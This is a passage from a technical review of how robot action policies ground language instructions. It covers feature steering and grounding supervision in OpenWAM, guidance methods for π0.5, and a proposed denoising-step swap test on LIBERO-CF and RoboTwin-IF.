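If the scene determines which object the robot chooses because I is too weak, strengthening I should change the robot's behaviour. Ji and colleagues tested this on 132 LIBERO-CF scenes with two candidate objects, running each scene once. Without retraining OpenWAM, they added 32 times I to the named object's patches at layer 8. The number of completed tasks rose from 5 (3.8 per cent) to 70 (53.0 per cent).

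In a separate test, they left I unchanged and shifted the features along U so that the signal linked to the scene favoured the named object. This raised the number to 67. OpenWAM still completed all or nearly all of the original tasks after either edit.

This is good evidence that these features can control which object the robot picks up, but weaker evidence that the robot normally fails because the two signals compete in exactly this way. The first edit was nearly three times the typical length of U in a single scene. The program also used simulator data to identify which patches belonged to the named object. Almost any large change to those patches might attract the arm. Adding a random vector of the same length would test how much the effect depends on the direction of I.

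Neither edit tests timing, because OpenWAM's features for the current camera image are the same at every denoising step.

### Training the first denoising step

Ji and colleagues also developed a training method, linear-decodability supervision, that makes the named object easier to read from the image features. During training, a small linear layer reads each image token and predicts which parts of its patch show the named object. It does this at three layers of the network. The errors add a second term to the usual loss:

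L = L_flow + 0.25·L_grounding

The extra layers are discarded after training. The method needs new instructions and outlines of the objects, but no demonstrations of the new tasks.

The decomposition suggests why this should strengthen I. Suppose the linear layer scores a patch by multiplying its features by a list of weights h. To rank the red cup higher under "red" and lower under "green", it needs

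⟨h, U + I⟩ > 0 and ⟨h, U − I⟩ < 0

which together require ⟨h, I⟩ to be larger than the absolute value of ⟨h, U⟩. The network can meet this condition by amplifying I. After training, the average I at layer 8 had grown from 3.4 to 14.1 and pointed in nearly the same direction as before, while U had shrunk slightly to 22.9.

On LIBERO-CF, OpenWAM's success rate rose from 5.1 to 65.1 per cent, and the share of trials in which it instead completed the scene's original task fell from 80.9 to 11.4 per cent. LingBot-VA improved less, from 12.3 to 29.8 per cent. In scenes for which training had included no outlines, OpenWAM succeeded in 49.6 per cent of trials. But its success rate on the ordinary LIBERO tasks fell from 94.0 to 89.2 per cent.

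Ji and colleagues applied the extra loss only at step 0, because the instruction had most of its effect there in Motus. The gains show that supervision at step 0 works. Because Ji and colleagues never trained a version with the loss at another step, the gains don't show that step 0 is the best place for it, and they aren't further evidence that the choice is made early.

The comparison might not be informative in OpenWAM, because the extra layers read those camera-image features, which are the same at every step, so a loss at step 5 would supervise nothing different. A useful comparison would need a model such as Motus, whose features change from step to step.

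### Guidance and the velocity difference

Classifier-free guidance, which many image generators use, can also strengthen a robot's instruction. It exaggerates the difference between the velocities with and without the instruction:

ṽ = v(x_t, t, ∅) + γ·[v(x_t, t, ℓ) − v(x_t, t, ∅)]

Here ∅ is an empty instruction and γ is the guidance weight. Setting γ = 1 gives the ordinary velocity, and a larger γ exaggerates the instruction's effect. The term in brackets is the local sensitivity, with ∅ as the alternative instruction.

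The robot policy in *Habilis-β* (2026) can use this formula. Its developers sometimes hid the instruction during training so the policy would learn to make predictions without one. They warn that a large γ can make the robot move too aggressively, so they rescale the guided velocity to the length of v(x_t, t, ℓ).

*ACG* (2025) describes the distribution of actions a that guidance aims for:

p_guided(a) ∝ p(a | ℓ)·[p(a | ℓ)/p(a | ∅)]^(γ−1)

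In the cup scene, this multiplies the odds of the red cup by 5^γ instead of 5. To overcome a scene prior of 99 to 1, γ would have to be about 2.9.

Combining velocities only approximates this distribution, and in the example the approximation is poor at step 0. The network's prediction of the finished chunk is −0.98μ without an instruction and −0.90μ with "red", where −μ is the green cup. With γ = 2.9 the guided prediction is −0.76μ, which is still close to the green cup, while even odds between the cups would give 0. If the first step determines which cup is chosen, guidance may need a much larger weight at that step than the formula for the distribution implies.

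### Guiding finished chunks

Fang and colleagues apply guidance after denoising instead. Their counterfactual action guidance generates one complete chunk with the instruction and another without it, then combines them:

chunk = x_∅ + γ·(x_ℓ − x_∅)

This also works for policies that don't use denoising. For π0.5 they set γ to 1.5.

Combining finished chunks can overshoot the target. Suppose the gripper ends at the green cup, (0, 10), without an instruction and at the red cup, (20, 20), with "red". With γ = 1.5, the combined chunk ends at (30, 25), well past the red cup. If both runs end at the green cup, the combined chunk does too, because there is no difference to amplify. The method should therefore work best when the instruction already shifts the movement slightly and the robot can correct its course in later chunks.

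The simplest version, which leaves out the instruction, raised π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-CF from 13.2 to 16.8 per cent. Wulff and Cangelosi found that π0.5 reacts strongly when the instruction is missing. A second version, which generates x_∅ with a separate model trained without instructions, reached 21.7 per cent.

Fang and colleagues also tried the usual approach from image generation, training one model with the instruction sometimes hidden. On the 15 spatial tasks, this model succeeded in 3.7 per cent of trials, compared with 24.4 per cent for the original π0.5. They attribute the drop to weaker language conditioning. In scenes with a strong prior, hiding the instruction may train the policy to act without it.

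### Separating two effects of an instruction

An instruction can reach π0.5's action tokens directly or through the image tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that these two routes can pull the arm in opposite directions.

When the requested object was moved but the instruction stayed the same, π0.5 reached the object in 29 of 200 trials. It never did so when the image tokens were blocked from attending to the instruction, but blocking the action tokens instead raised the number to 64. The instruction's route through the image tokens therefore helped the robot find the object, while its direct route to the action tokens often sent the robot to the object's old position.

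Ordinary guidance strengthens both effects together. Pathway-Separated Guidance, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in November 2026, measures them separately:

v_g = v − v(image tokens can't read the object names)

v_d = v − v(action tokens can't read the instruction)

ṽ = v + 5·v_g − v_d

The program calculates all three velocities for the same noisy chunk at every denoising step. It applies the change to the arm's movement but not to the gripper.

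Zhang and colleagues compared this method with the training-free version of Fang and colleagues' guidance. The table gives success rates for π0.5. The LIBERO-CF figures cover three of its four task sets.

| Method | Ordinary LIBERO tasks | Moved objects | LIBERO-CF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 96.7% | 31.7% | 12.3% |
| Counterfactual action guidance | 87.7% | 29.6% | 17.9% |
| Pathway-Separated Guidance | 95.2% | 44.7% | 18.2% |

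The two methods perform nearly equally on LIBERO-CF. Separating the routes helps mainly when objects have moved and a recalled location is therefore wrong. The largest gain came on LIBERO-Object with moved objects, where success rose from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent.

The two routes could also act at different denoising steps, but a complete instruction swap cannot separate them because it measures their combined effect. The method already calculates a local sensitivity for each route, v_g and v_d, at every step. Plotting their lengths against the noise level would easily show whether the robot recalls a familiar place earlier or later than it uses the object's position in the image.

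### Should guidance depend on the noise level?

We found no robot policy that varies language guidance by noise level. Fang and colleagues apply one weight to finished chunks, so their guidance doesn't act at any particular noise level. Zhang and colleagues use the same two weights at every step.

In image generation, varying guidance with the noise level helps. Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, used guidance only for a middle range of noise levels. With their largest image generator, this improved FID from 1.81 to 1.40. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The best setting used guidance in 6 of 32 steps, which corresponds to about t = 0.62 down to 0.16 on the straight path if the data keep the same scale.

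They found that guidance at high noise was harmful because it pushed the results towards a few standard compositions for each prompt. At low noise it made little difference. But the best range depended on how they measured quality. A second score, based on a different network's image features, was best with guidance from about t = 0.83 to 0.38.

Tests that switched guidance on or off at one step at a time consistently underestimated the harm. The harm apparently builds up over several steps, so robot experiments should test ranges of steps as well as single ones.

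*TrajCFG* (2026) gives each token of the generated image its own guidance weight, based on feedback during denoising. In a robot policy, the equivalent would be a separate weight for each command in the chunk.

The best noise range for guidance in image generation may be wrong for robots. Losing variety is a fault in an image generator, but a robot asked for the red cup should go to the red cup every time. Strong guidance at high noise might therefore be useful if the policy selects its target at those steps. It could still push the action chunk towards movements unlike any in the training data, or reduce the variety a robot needs in how it grasps.

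A direct test would apply the same guidance only at steps 0 to 2, 3 to 6 or 7 to 9 of a ten-step policy, and record which object the arm reaches and whether the grasp succeeds. If guidance at steps 0 to 2 changes the object and guidance at steps 7 to 9 changes only the grasp, that would support the idea that the policy chooses the object early. If guidance has no effect in any range, the instruction's influence may be too weak for guidance to amplify.

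### A swap test with two objects

No published swap test has measured at which denoising steps the object named in an instruction determines which object the robot chooses. Such a test needs pairs of instructions that differ only in the object they name, and a policy that reliably follows both.

LIBERO-Goal is a convenient place to start because its tasks share a scene and all four policies that Jiang and colleagues tested succeed in at least 97 per cent of trials with the original instructions. But the tasks differ in more than the object's name, and a policy may have learned a fixed route for each instruction.

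RoboTwin-IF, the simulated benchmark from which Ji and colleagues took their Motus scenes, fits the purpose better. It includes 25 picking scenes with paired instructions, such as "Lift the scanner from the table" and "Lift the remote from the table". OpenWAM was trained on demonstrations of only one instruction in each pair. Given the other instruction, it touched the named object in 6.4 per cent of trials before linear-decodability supervision and in 99.6 per cent afterwards. After supervision, it completed the task in 71.2 per cent of these trials, and it still succeeded in 97.6 per cent of trials with demonstrated instructions, including placing tasks. Since the supervision might affect when the instruction takes effect, the test should include a version of OpenWAM trained on ordinary demonstrations of both tasks.

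A few extra demonstrations may be enough to teach a policy that generates only actions to follow both instructions. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 mainly on one task per scene. Adding two demonstrations of putting a cup in a basket raised its success at that task from 0 to 8 out of 10.

The objects should also trade places in half the scenes. If the arm follows the named object to its new position, the instruction swap measures when the robot chooses an object, but if the arm returns to the old position, it measures when the robot recalls a familiar movement.

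The first action chunk may be enough for most of the test, because Ji and colleagues found in OpenWAM that the direction of the first 32 commands predicted very well which object the robot would grasp first. Complete trials would take longer, since nine intermediate split points, both swap directions, 25 scenes and ten seeds make 4,500 trials, plus 500 without a swap.

The experiment should also vary the distance between the objects, to test the prediction that the choice comes later when the objects are close together, unless a generated video has already determined it.
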